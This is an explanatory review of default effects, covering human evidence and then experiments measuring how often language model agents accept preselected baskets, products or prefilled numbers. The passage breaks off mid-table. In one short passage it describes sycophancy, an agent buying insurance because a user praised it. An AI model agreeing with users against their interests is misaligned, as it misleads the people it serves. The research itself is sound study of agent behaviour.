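# Default effects in language model agents and who controls the choices they are shown

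## Defaults and why people keep them

A default is the option that takes effect unless the chooser changes it. Pension schemes, organ donor registers and online shops set defaults, and since the 1980s psychologists and economists have measured how often people leave them in place. Software agents now encounter the same defaults. These agents are language models that act for a user by reading pages, calling tools and making choices over several steps.

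Suppose someone asks an agent for the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on Friday and says nothing about insurance. The agent finds the flight, enters the passenger's name and reaches a payment page where the airline has already ticked a box for travel insurance at €24. If the agent presses "pay", the user has bought insurance, and it is hard to say who made that choice. The airline's page designer ticked the box, but anyone could have cleared it. The company that runs the agent may have instructed it to finish bookings without bothering users over small sums. The agent pressed "pay", possibly without comparing the policy with any alternative.

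A language model agent runs in a loop. The software around the model, called its scaffold, gives it a block of text containing its instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. If the model responds with a tool call, such as a flight search or a button click, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to choose its next call. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, built a small version of this loop for an experiment, in which the model is given a text table of hidden numbers and can call functions to reveal a cell, select a basket of prizes, or accept or decline a default basket.

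Different people write the parts of that block. The developer or the deploying company writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything from the user. The user writes the request. Each tool's author writes a description that the model uses to decide whether to call the tool. The airline writes the page, and advertisers or reviewers may have added passages to it. The company that trained the model may have written none of this text, but its training shaped how the model responds to all of it. By the time the payment page loads, the user's words may be one sentence among several thousand.

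### The basic terms

Choice architecture is the way options are presented to a chooser, including which one the designer has preselected, their order, wording and labels, and how easy they are to inspect. A nudge is a feature of that presentation that shifts choices without removing options or changing their payoffs much. The ticked insurance box is a nudge because anyone can clear it for free. If the airline charged €50 to clear it, it would no longer be a nudge.

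The default effect is how much making an option the default changes how often people or models choose it. Researchers measure it with more than one comparison. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) compares the share of people who end up with an option when they must act to refuse it (opt-out) with the share who end up with it when they must act to get it (opt-in). *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) compares language models' responses when a value is prefilled with their responses to the same question without a default. The two methods can give very different numbers for the same choice.

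### Pensions and organ donation

One of the two best-known findings comes from retirement saving. New employees in the United States traditionally had to sign up for a 401(k), a tax-favoured retirement account offered through an employer. Some employers began enrolling everyone and letting them opt out. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea compared the two arrangements and, according to Jachimowicz and colleagues, found that employees were 50% more likely to take part under automatic enrolment.

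Automatic enrolment increases savings by less than it increases participation. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) found that much of the effect is lost over the longer run because employees change jobs often, sometimes before the employer's matching contributions fully belong to them, and withdraw a large part of their balance when they leave. The July version of the paper, posted by Laibson and Beshears (2024), estimates the long-run gain from automatic enrolment in nine plans at 0.6% of income. It also reports that among employees whose contribution rate rose over time unless they objected, only 39% went along with the first increase, and more dropped out later. People do leave defaults when they encounter them repeatedly and see the cost in their pay.

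In a 2003 study of organ donation, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. They told one group that residents were not donors unless they opted in, told another that residents were donors unless they opted out, and asked a third to choose with no default. Changing the answer took one mouse click. Under opt-in 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default. The gap between the two defaults was 40 percentage points, but the three-point gap between opt-out and no default was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the effect came from the opt-in default lowering the share who agreed.

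Johnson and Goldstein then looked at European registers. In four countries with opt-in rules, between 4% and 28% of people counted as consenting. In the opt-out countries, between 86% and almost 100% did. The Netherlands, an opt-in country of under 16 million people, had mailed more than 12 million letters asking citizens to register, but the rate did not change.

These percentages can easily be over-read. In an opt-out country, a person who has never heard of the register counts as consenting, and consent doesn't always lead to donation, because relatives may object, doctors may hesitate to rely on a default, and there may be no suitable recipient. Johnson and Goldstein also analyzed actual donations between 1991 and 2001. After they controlled for religion, education and transplant infrastructure, the opt-out rule was associated with a rise from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, about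 16%, which is far smaller than the gap in consent. Registration does matter once someone has died in circumstances that allow donation. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite data from New England for 2010 to 2012 in which recovery rates were 32 to 44 percentage points higher when the potential donor had registered. A review of the policy evidence, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), treats presumed consent as one factor among many and urges investment in the hospital systems that recover and transplant organs.

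### How large the effect is, and where it varies

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled the experiments available up to May 2017, which comprised 58 datasets from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between two groups in units of the spread among individuals. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the datasets where people made a yes-or-no choice, opt-out defaults raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

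Results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and two ran the other way, with people less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation between results. Defaults worked better in consumer choices, meaning decisions about buying a product or service, and apparently less well in environmental ones. The researchers speculated that people may have weaker preferences about purchases. It made no detectable difference whether a study took place in the field or the laboratory, online or on paper, or with real money at stake. Together, the study characteristics explained little of the variation, so someone who sets a new default can expect it to work but can't predict well how large the effect will be. The insurance box is at least a consumer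 choice, the kind where defaults have had the strongest effect on people.

Repetition and time also seem to weaken defaults. Montero-Porras and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people drew from a shared resource. A prefilled amount changed how much people took at first, but the effect faded over later rounds after the experimenters removed the default. In *The Limits of Defaults*, four experiments and a small meta-analysis indicated that a default's advantage was largest when people had to decide quickly, and trivial or absent when they took longer.

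### Three explanations

Researchers usually explain default effects in three ways. The first is effort, since keeping the default spares people a form or a phone call and the work of figuring out what they want. The second is an implied recommendation. Craig McKenzie and colleagues argued in 2006 that people take a default as a sign of what the person who set it would advise. If so, defaults should be weaker when people distrust whoever designed the choice, and one study that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite found this. The third is that the default becomes a reference point. Once people regard it as something they already have, giving it up looks like a loss, and they weigh losses more than equal gains.

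Dinner, Johnson and colleagues tried to separate these channels in *Partitioning Default Effects* (2011), using a choice between light bulbs. Participants imagined that a contractor had renovated their home and fitted one type of bulb throughout, either cheap, inefficient incandescent bulbs or more expensive, efficient fluorescent ones. The contractor offered to swap them at no extra cost. When incandescent bulbs were already installed, 43.8% of participants chose them, compared with 20.2% when the installed bulbs were fluorescent.

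Before choosing, the participants had listed their thoughts about the decision, and afterwards they rated how far ease or the contractor's apparent wishes had moved them. The ratings did not predict who kept the default. The lists did. The researchers scored the order of each list as

Order = 2 × (MR of thoughts for the alternative − MR of thoughts for the default) / n

where MR is the median rank, n is the number of thoughts, and a thought against one bulb counts as a thought for the other. Someone who writes two thoughts for the default and then two for the alternative has median ranks of 1.5 and 3.5, which gives 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) / 4 = 1, the maximum. People tended to list the merits of the installed bulb earlier and in greater number, and this difference statistically accounted for the default effect. The proposed mechanism is one of memory: the default prompts the question "why keep this?",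 and the answers that come to mind first crowd out those on the other side. In a later experiment the researchers changed the order in which people had to list their reasons, and this could reduce the default effect. That is better evidence of a cause than the correlation alone.

In the meta-analysis, two trained coders rated how strongly each default study's design was likely to activate each channel. Effects were larger in studies that scored higher on implied recommendation and in studies where the default looked like the status quo. Ease made no difference to effect size. The light-bulb study and the meta-analysis therefore both support the reference point, but their results differ on recommendation, where the light-bulb study relied on people's own accounts of their motives.

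Neither result rules out effort as a cause, because few of the experiments varied it. Effort varies a lot outside the laboratory. Chile at one point replaced a tick box for leaving the donor register with a notarised statement, and Johnson and Goldstein thought such paperwork was one reason the gap between countries was larger than the gap in their one-click experiment. *Default pull* adds inattention as a cause, since a person who never notices the box keeps whatever is in it. Which of these explanations could apply to a language model is a separate question, because a model has no forms to post and no possessions.

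### The dispute over publication bias

All of this evidence comes from published studies, and journals prefer studies that find an effect. If studies that find no effect go unpublished, the published average is too high. This concern became a public debate in 2022, after Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from nudges of all kinds, including defaults, and reported an average of d = 0.43.

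Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They fitted many statistical models of how results might go missing and gave the most weight to those that best predicted the published data. The average effect fell to 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. The paper's title is accurate but easy to misread, because the data were about equally compatible with a small average effect and with none. For nudges that only supply information, there was strong evidence that the average effect was zero. For "structure" nudges, which change how the options are organised and include defaults, the average dropped from 0.58 to 0.12, and it was again unclear whether it differed from zero. When the analysis used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average for structure nudges was 0.23, and the data favoured a real effect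 by about three to one.

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected to averaging the effects of such different interventions. One study in the collection found that cafeteria diners ate more on days when the staff served larger portions, and serving larger portions has little in common with changing a pension form. Maier and colleagues agreed in their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles that the variation between studies was an important issue. Their original letter had noted that some nudges might work even if the average effect is zero.

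Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) attributes the near-zero average to an assumption in the correction models, that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Because 91% of published effects are positive, a curve centred near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. A lopsided distribution, with many tiny positive effects and a few big ones, would produce the same published record with hardly anything missing, and the data are consistent with either explanation. The article's own estimate, for positive results only, is d = 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. An average that excludes negative results will tend to be positive, so this figure describes how big the successes are, not how often a new nudge will succeed. The question is still disputed, and Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of adjustment to climate interventions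 in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* and reach the conclusion in their title.

This weakens the case for defaults less than the case for most other nudges. Barnabás Szászi and colleagues, who also estimated a corrected average effect near zero for nudges, advised against expecting large and consistent effects but named defaults as one of the few exceptions. Jachimowicz and colleagues' own checks suggested that if any results were missing from the record, they were large effects. However, they warned that one of these tests is unreliable when studies differ as much as theirs do, and the checks are older and cruder than the 2022 methods. It seems safe to conclude that defaults often change what people choose, but the figure of 27 percentage points is much less reliable as a forecast for any particular form or page.

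### Effects that resemble a default effect

Several other influences can produce the same choice as a default, and an experiment has to keep them apart.

Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of affairs beyond what its merits justify. It can occur without a default, as when a traveller who has used the same insurer for five years picks it again from a list with nothing preselected, although a rival offers the same cover for less. For a new customer, the airline's ticked box is a default but not the status quo, because the customer has never had the policy and would still get it by doing nothing. The two often coincide, which is why the reference-point explanation treats a default as a kind of instant status quo.

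Anchoring is the pull of a number seen earlier on a later estimate or choice. If the page first mentions an €80 premium policy, €24 may start to look cheap, even though neither is preselected. A prefilled number can be both a default and an anchor. If a tip field already contains 15%, a customer who leaves it there has kept the default. A customer who changes it to 14%, but would have given 10% on an empty form, has moved away from the default and may still be anchored to it. Montero-Porras and colleagues therefore compute two measures, one for choices that land exactly on the prefilled value and one that also gives credit for movement towards it.

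A position effect comes from where an option appears in a list or on a page. Suppose the airline shows three fares with none selected, and the agent takes the top one. Shuffling the list would show whether the agent chose that fare for its position or for the fare itself. Cherep and colleagues cite earlier work in which the order of multiple-choice options changed language models' answers. If a study always puts the default first, its results can't distinguish a default effect from a position effect.

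Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is a response to the user's views rather than to a default set by the seller. If a user remarks that insurance is always worth having, a sycophantic agent may buy it for a fully refundable ticket when it would otherwise have advised against it. This can happen even when the insurance box is unchecked by default.

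## How often agents accept a preselected option

The most detailed test of defaults on language model agents comes from *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026). Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played a game about baskets of prizes, and the study compared their choices with those of people who had played it earlier. The project began with a workshop paper, *Superficial Alignment, Subtle Divergence, and Nudge Sensitivity in LLM Decision-Making*, which tested only defaults. In May 2025 Cherep and colleagues posted a first version of the full study, with eight models. The two versions of the full study mostly agree, and the figures below come from the later one unless otherwise noted.

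### The basket game

The human data come from experiments that Frederick Callaway, Mathew Hardy and Thomas Griffiths published in *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023). They adapted Mouselab, an older laboratory method in which participants click on a cell to see the number behind it. *Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) explains that they used clicks because an experimenter can count and charge for them, whereas nobody else can observe the effort a person puts into thinking about one more feature of an option. Their theory, resource-rational analysis, assumes that people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of reaching it, and do so nearly as well as possible.

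In each game the player picks one basket. A basket holds between 0 and 10 prizes of each type, five on average, and the player can see how many points each type is worth but not how many prizes of that type a basket holds. The values of the types always add up to 30. If the types are worth p₁, p₂ and so on, and the chosen basket holds b₁, b₂ and so on, then

Net payoff = (p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + …) − 2 × (number of cells revealed)

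The games ranged from two baskets with two types of prize to five baskets with five types. A player who picks blindly earns 150 points on average, which is five prizes of each type multiplied by prize values that add up to 30. The resource-rational optimum is about 183.6 points. People received one cent for every 30 points, so uncovering a cell cost them less than a tenth of a cent.

In half of the games, the researchers began by offering the player the basket with the most prizes, regardless of what the prizes were worth. A player who accepted moved on to the next game, and one who declined carried on as if there had been no offer. The instructions explained that the offered basket was worth the most when all prizes were equally valuable, so a player knew why the offer might be good and when to doubt it.

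Suppose a game has two baskets. The first holds 3 prizes of type A and 9 of type B, and the second holds 7 of type A and 4 of type B. The first is the default because it has more prizes, 12 against 11. If every prize is worth 15 points, the first basket is worth 15 × 3 + 15 × 9 = 180 points and the second is worth 165, so the player should accept the default. If A is worth 20 points and B is worth 10, the first basket is worth 150 and the second is worth 180. A player who declined the default and uncovered all four cells would lose 8 points, take the second basket and finish with 172, which is 22 more than accepting would have earned. When the values of A and B add up to 30, as they do in both cases, the default is better if A is worth less than about 16.7 points. The player can't calculate that threshold before seeing the cells but does see the values, and very unequal values are a reason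 to look inside before accepting.

The player has to answer yes or no to the offered basket, so it is not quite a default. The instructions in the first version call it the "recommended" basket, while the answering tool's description calls it the "default" basket. A high acceptance rate could therefore come from following advice as well as from leaving things as they are. Montero-Porras and colleagues found that the wording of a default changes how far models follow it.

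### What people and models chose

People chose the default basket 88% of the time when it was offered to them and the same basket 51% of the time when there was no offer, a default effect of 37 percentage points. Most models also chose it about half the time without an offer. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which rose from 34% without the offer to 99% with it, the largest increase of any model.

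| Player | Chose the offered basket |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3 Mini, Claude 3 Haiku | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5 Mini | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89–91% (first version) |
| People | 88% |
| GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No significant difference from people |

Seven of the fourteen models, mostly older or smaller ones, took the default significantly more often than people did. The gap looks modest in percentage points because people already took the default 88% of the time, so it could be at most 12 points. It looks larger when measured by refusals, since people ended up with another basket in about one game in eight and four of the models never did.

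The rates in the table count the basket a player ended up with, even if the player had first declined it. In the first version, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined the default at the start of every game unless its prompt included examples of human play, but it usually chose the same basket later. Counting only its first answers would have made it look unaffected by defaults. It earned 175.6 points in games with an offer and 159.6 in games without one, averaged over all the prompts. Declining an offer leaves the rest of the game unchanged, so much of that gain probably came from knowing which basket held the most prizes.

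People accepted the default less often than most models, but they also did not judge well when to refuse it. The first version reports that they accepted it at the start about equally often whether or not it was the best basket.

### Whether accepting was a mistake

Cherep and colleagues describe the models as hypersensitive to nudges, meaning that they respond more strongly than people do. The word suggests a fault, but the earnings in the default games show little sign of one.

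In the first version, the four models that always took the default earned 179.54 points on average. Their scores were identical because they took the same baskets and spent no points on information. People earned 174.92 in the same games, which was not a statistically significant difference. Always accepting the default earned about 4 points, or 2%, less than the optimum of 183.64. To do better, a player would have had to work out which defaults to refuse without spending more than those 4 points on information.

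Without an offer, some models earned less than the 150 points they could expect from picking blindly. GPT-4o Mini earned 143 because it often uncovered entire rows or columns, which used up more points than the information was worth. GPT-3.5 Turbo uncovered almost no cells and earned 146. People earned 161 in these games and GPT-5 earned 167. Accepting every offer was worth more than 36 points a game to GPT-4o Mini, so this was a sensible policy for it.

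Cherep and colleagues accept that the defaults raised earnings, but argue that the higher earnings hide the problem. The models did well because the offered basket was often good, and they would have accepted a bad one just as readily. They often differed from people more in behaviour than in earnings, so a benchmark that records only the final score would not detect the difference in behaviour.

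How much this matters depends on who sets the default. The researchers chose theirs by a rule that favours the player, whereas an airline that preselects insurance is trying to raise its own revenue. If the researchers had offered a random basket, a player who always accepted would have earned 150 points on average, 11 fewer than people earned by searching for themselves. Models might have accepted such an offer less often, since the researchers could not honestly have recommended it in the instructions. The default games do not test this, so the high acceptance rates show that many models accept defaults almost automatically, but not that doing so harms the user.

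Harm does not require an attacker either. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Cherep as saying that attacks can potentially be detected and removed, while "nudges will always exist". Every form has to present its options somehow, so an agent filling one in will encounter defaults that nobody designed with agents in mind.

### Random suggestions

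The suggestion games come closer to testing harm, because the researchers picked the suggested basket at random. In an early suggestion, the player saw a message such as "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" before doing anything else. In a late suggestion, the researchers added a basket after the player made a provisional choice. Both suggestions revealed the largest number in the suggested basket for free.

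Accepting a random basket can be sensible, because the free number can suggest a high total. In one illustration from the first version, A prizes are worth 19 points and B prizes 11. Eight A prizes bring in 152 points, and an average number of B prizes would add about 55, so the basket looks far better than an unseen one and a careful player would accept it. If A prizes were worth only 2 points and B prizes 28, the same eight A prizes would add 16 points. The basket would then be worth roughly as much as a blind pick, and a careful player would keep looking.

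People took early suggestions 35% of the time. At least eight models took them significantly more often, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini. In the first version, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest rate, at 99%, while GPT-4o took 64%. At their default reasoning settings, o3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not differ significantly from people.

This time, early suggestions did not help people, who earned about 171 points with or without them. In the first version, all eight models earned significantly less than people, between 137 and 159 points. Suggestions don't explain all of that shortfall, because several of the models also earned less in the games without them. GPT-4o gives a clearer comparison because it matched people at 171 points without a suggestion but earned 159 or fewer with an early one. Of the fourteen models in the later version, only the same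 four reasoning models did as well as people when suggestions appeared.

People accepted 25% of late suggestions. Many models accepted between 42% and 77%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 13% and o3 Mini only 7%. The researchers take the differences between early and late acceptance as a sign that timing alone affected the models' choices, since timing does not change what a basket is worth. This is only partly convincing, because a player who has already found a good basket has less reason to switch, and people also accepted fewer suggestions late than early. Games in which the new basket was worse than the one the player had already chosen provide better evidence. In the first version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o often switched to the worse basket, while the Claude and Gemini models and o3 Mini did so less often.

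The human acceptance rates for suggestions also changed between versions, from 37% for early suggestions and 34% for late ones to 35% and 25%. The two versions use different statistical models, which may explain the change. The human baseline affects which models count as hypersensitive. In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 43% of late suggestions, which was not significantly different from the human rate of 34%.

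### Cheaper cells and free information

In another set of games, the researchers reduced the points deducted for uncovering one type of prize from 3 to 1, which they call information highlighting. This is a borderline case of a nudge because it changes the deduction. They picked the type at random, so it was only sometimes the most valuable one and the best place to start looking.

People looked first at the discounted type 94% of the time when it was the most valuable one, and 57% of the time when it was not. In the second case, GPT-4o looked there first 83% of the time, GPT-5 Mini 95% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 100%. Again o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet behaved much like people, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 86%, did not. Even when the discount was on the most valuable type, two older models usually started elsewhere. GPT-3.5 Turbo looked there first 24% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 1%.

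This looks less serious than the suggestion results when measured by earnings. In the first version, every model earned more with the discount than without it, because cheaper information helps any player who uses it. A player who starts in the wrong row loses a point or two and can still look elsewhere, but accepting the wrong basket ends the game.

The last set of games tested whether models could benefit from a well-designed nudge. The researchers uncovered six cells at the start. They always chose three at random, and depending on the condition, they chose the other three at random, by how extreme the values were, or with the resource-rational model of human play. People's earnings rose across these conditions from 163 to 170 to 175 points. GPT-5 rose from 172 to 177 to 180 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 157 to 162 to 176, while GPT-4o Mini stayed between 130 and 138 in all three. So most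 of the models could distinguish useful from useless information when it was presented as numbers in a table. Cherep and colleagues also tried designing reveals specifically for language models, but for the stronger reasoning models these were hardly better than the ones designed for people.

### Step-by-step prompts, human examples and extra reasoning

Cherep and colleagues tried to fix the problem with two common prompting methods. One was to ask the model to reason step by step before acting. The other was to put twelve games played by people into the prompt. In the first version, six games had no offer, three showed someone accepting the default and three showed someone declining it.

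Neither method removed the sensitivity to nudges. Step-by-step prompting had little effect even on how models searched, while human examples had more. The researchers used a statistic called D to compare how many cells people and models uncovered. D is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. In the default experiment of the first version, the three GPT models scored between 0.71 and 0.76 with plain instructions. With human examples, D fell to between 0.16 and 0.34 for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3 Mini. These models then uncovered about as many cells as people do, but they still responded too strongly to nudges.

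Extra reasoning was more effective at reducing acceptance of the default. Customers can set how much text recent models may generate before acting. At the minimal setting, GPT-5 took the default basket 99% of the time, about as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Acceptance fell as the researchers raised the setting. At medium effort, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all took the default less often than people. The same model can therefore be hypersensitive to defaults or more resistant than a person, depending on a setting that an agent's user may never see.

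GPT-5's handling of suggestions improved little until effort rose above the low setting. It accepted 64% of early suggestions with minimal effort and 60% with low effort, while people accepted 35%. When some cells were discounted, more effort made GPT-5 less likely to start with a discounted row that was not the most valuable, but made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to do so.

Even at low reasoning effort, GPT-5 generated roughly 200 to 500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per step, and each game in the default experiment took 1 to 12 steps. At the prices of the time, playing these games cost nearly 30 times as much with low effort as with minimal effort, and more than 100 times as much with medium effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much with a default as without one, perhaps because it used extra tokens to evaluate the default.

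Extra reasoning could gain very little in the default games, because nearly all models earned between 175 and 179 points. It is more likely to be worth paying for when suggestions are random, since weaker models lost points in that case and the strongest reasoning models did not. An agent usually can't tell in advance which situation it is in, and a company that chooses the cheapest setting for routine purchases will have the agent that is easiest to influence.

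### A grocery shop with newer models

The newest models in the basket study date from 2025. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a different task. The agents used a web browser to buy groceries from a mock online shop for a meal with friends. The shop sold two products in each of six categories, such as milk, pasta and coffee beans. In the default condition, the page preselected one of the two products. The agent could switch with a click and revise its choices again on a summary page.

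This is a default in the full sense, unlike the offered basket. The researchers shuffled the order of the products for every agent, so position could not explain the result. Half of the agents saw one product of each pair preselected and the other half saw its rival preselected, so a product's own appeal could not explain the result either.

Each of the six models completed 600 shopping trips, half with reasoning off and half with high reasoning effort. Without a nudge, agents chose the target product about 50% of the time. When the page preselected it, they kept it 92% of the time with reasoning off and 86% with high reasoning effort. The roughly ninefold increase in likelihood that Halimeh and colleagues describe is an increase in the odds, not in the share of choices. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely.

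| Model | Kept the default, reasoning off | Kept the default, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% |

High reasoning removed the default effect in Gemini 3.5 Flash but made almost no difference in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Reasoning helped most in two of the three larger models, which fits the pattern in the basket game, but a company could not assume that switching it on will protect its users. High reasoning also increased how often agents followed a customer-satisfaction label, from 96% to 98%.

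The shop experiment also leaves open whether accepting the default does any harm. The researchers asked each agent to select its "preferred product" and gave no budget, brand or dietary requirement, so no choice was wrong. An agent with no reason to prefer either carton of milk loses nothing by keeping the one already selected. The agents may still have had preferences, because the researchers balanced the targets so that any preferences would cancel out. A model that always chose the same milk would therefore also have scored the 50% seen in the control condition. If the agents did have preferences, the default overrode many of them.

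The same group then ran a nearly identical shop with three "decision models", a new kind of system that assigns a probability to each available option instead of generating text. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models kept the preselected product in 97.5% to 99.9% of choices. Without a nudge, they chose the same products 47% to 49% of the time. A complete shopping trip took 5.8 seconds on average and cost about a tenth of a cent, which makes such models attractive for routine purchases. The researchers slightly changed the task text and the browser software, so the rates are not strictly comparable with those for language models.

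The near-total acceptance may also overstate the default's influence, because at every step the software carried out the option with the highest probability. A model that gave 55% to moving on to the next category and 45% to switching products would move on every time, just like a model that gave 99% to moving on. A researcher would need to see the probabilities to tell the two models apart.

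## How the wording of a default changes its pull

Montero-Porras and colleagues gave seven language models two decisions about shared resources, filled in a number in advance, and varied the sentence that introduced it. They looked directly at the probabilities and found that the same model could assign nearly all of its probability to the prefilled number or almost none, depending on that sentence.

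### The two games

In the extraction game, four players share a resource such as a fishery, and each decides how many tokens to take from it, from 0 to 30. Nobody knows what the others will take. If the group takes X tokens in total, then

Value of each token = 2.3 − 0.025X

so every token that one player takes makes everyone's tokens worth less. If all four players take 11, the total is 44, each token is worth 1.2 and each player earns 13.2. A player who takes 23 while the others stay at 11 earns 20.7, and the others drop to 9.9. If all four take 23, the tokens are worth nothing.

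Economists call this a common-pool resource game. The group earns the most when each player takes about 11.5 tokens. When everyone takes about 18, nobody can gain by changing only their own number (a Nash equilibrium), but each player earns just 9. The researchers prefilled 0, 11, 18, 23, 26 or 30. They called 26 "indefensible" because it matches no benchmark, and argued that a model choosing it could only be following the default. But 26 is the most profitable choice for a player who expects the other three to take 40 tokens between them, so a model could also choose it for profit. The model's choice without a default is therefore a better baseline than the label "indefensible".

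In the contribution game, each of four players starts with 50 units of experimental money and gives between 0 and 30 to a shared fund. If the fund reaches 60, players keep everything they did not give. If it falls short, they keep only a tenth of that. When everyone gives an equal share of 15, each player keeps 35. A player who gives nothing keeps 50 if the others reach the threshold and 5 if they don't. These rules come from the prompt the models saw. The paper's main text describes a version in which players get their contributions back if the group succeeds, which would remove most of the temptation to give nothing. The researchers prefilled the contribution as 0, 15 or 30. A high default encourages overuse in the extraction game but helps the group reach its threshold in the contribution game.

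### Reading a whole distribution from one answer

Before writing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one. Users normally don't see the probabilities, but some providers return them for the few most likely tokens. When the whole answer is one number, a single request can show that a model would answer "18" in 60% of attempts and "20" in another 25%. Without these probabilities, a researcher would have to ask the same question many times and count the answers.

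Some models write 23 as two tokens, "2" and then "3", so for those models the researchers multiplied the two probabilities. If the first digit is 2 with probability 0.8, and 3 follows a 2 with probability 0.5, the probability of 23 is 0.4. The researchers counted a lone "2" as an answer only if the text ended there, since otherwise its probability would have included the probability of 20 or 23.

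The researchers requested the five most likely tokens at each step and discarded any result in which the valid answers among them had a total probability below 90%. If a model spread its probability evenly over six numbers, its result would be discarded, because five of them cover only 83%. The results therefore describe cases in which the models had fairly clear preferences.

The researchers could only test models that provided the probabilities their method required. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B. They left out Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models, which did not provide the probabilities.

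*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) warns that scoring models by token probabilities can exaggerate their sensitivity to wording, because it misses correct answers that a model phrases differently from the expected answer. This is less of a concern here because there are few ways to write 26, and the 0.90 rule removes cases in which much of the probability went to something other than a valid number.

### Net pull

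Net pull is the probability a model gives an option when it is the default, minus the probability it gives that option when the prompt has no default. For a prefilled number d,

Net pull = P(d, with d prefilled) − P(d, with no default)

Suppose that, with no default, a model chooses 10 tokens with probability 0.7, 20 tokens with probability 0.2 and 26 tokens with probability 0.1. When the researchers prefill 26, these probabilities become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The net pull is the change in the probability of choosing 26, which is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. It would be 0 if prefilling changed nothing, and negative if prefilling 26 made the model less likely to choose it.

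In this example some probability also moved from 10 to 20, which is closer to the default of 26 but does not count towards net pull. The researchers' second measure includes such movement by comparing average distances from the default. Here the average distance falls from 12.4 to 3.4, a drop of about 73%. Across the study the two measures usually ranked results similarly, more so in the extraction game than in the contribution game.

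### Four sentences compared

Every prompt with a default contained a line such as "Your extraction this round: 26." followed by one of four sentences. The table gives the mean net pull for each sentence across all models and prefilled values, with 26 as a placeholder for the value.

| Sentence after the prefilled line | Extraction game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.53 | 0.41 |
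| "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The "whatever number you prefer" sentence had the lowest mean in both games. In the extraction game, its mean across models was the lowest for each of the six prefilled values. The sentence therefore weakened a default of 11, which would have helped the group, as well as defaults that would have harmed it. Compared with the "pre-selected" sentence, the "system suggests" sentence raised the mean in the extraction game and lowered it in the contribution game.

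Many individual results were close to 0 or 1, so the means do not describe a typical response. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, offer a likely reason. They asked models to answer opinion surveys as imagined respondents, and on more than half of the questions the same respondent gave the same answer every time. Models trained to follow instructions concentrated their probability on a single option, and did so more than the untuned versions in every model family the researchers could compare. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, a default tends either to change that answer or to leave it unchanged.

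### The same model with different sentences

The next table shows the probability that each model gave to 26 in the extraction game after the researchers had prefilled 26 as the default. These probabilities include whatever the model would have given 26 without a default, so they are not net pulls. The difference is small for GPT-5.4, because without a default it gave each of the six tested values at most about 0.05.

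| Model | "Pre-selected" | "Pre-filled" | "Whatever number you prefer" | "System suggests" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
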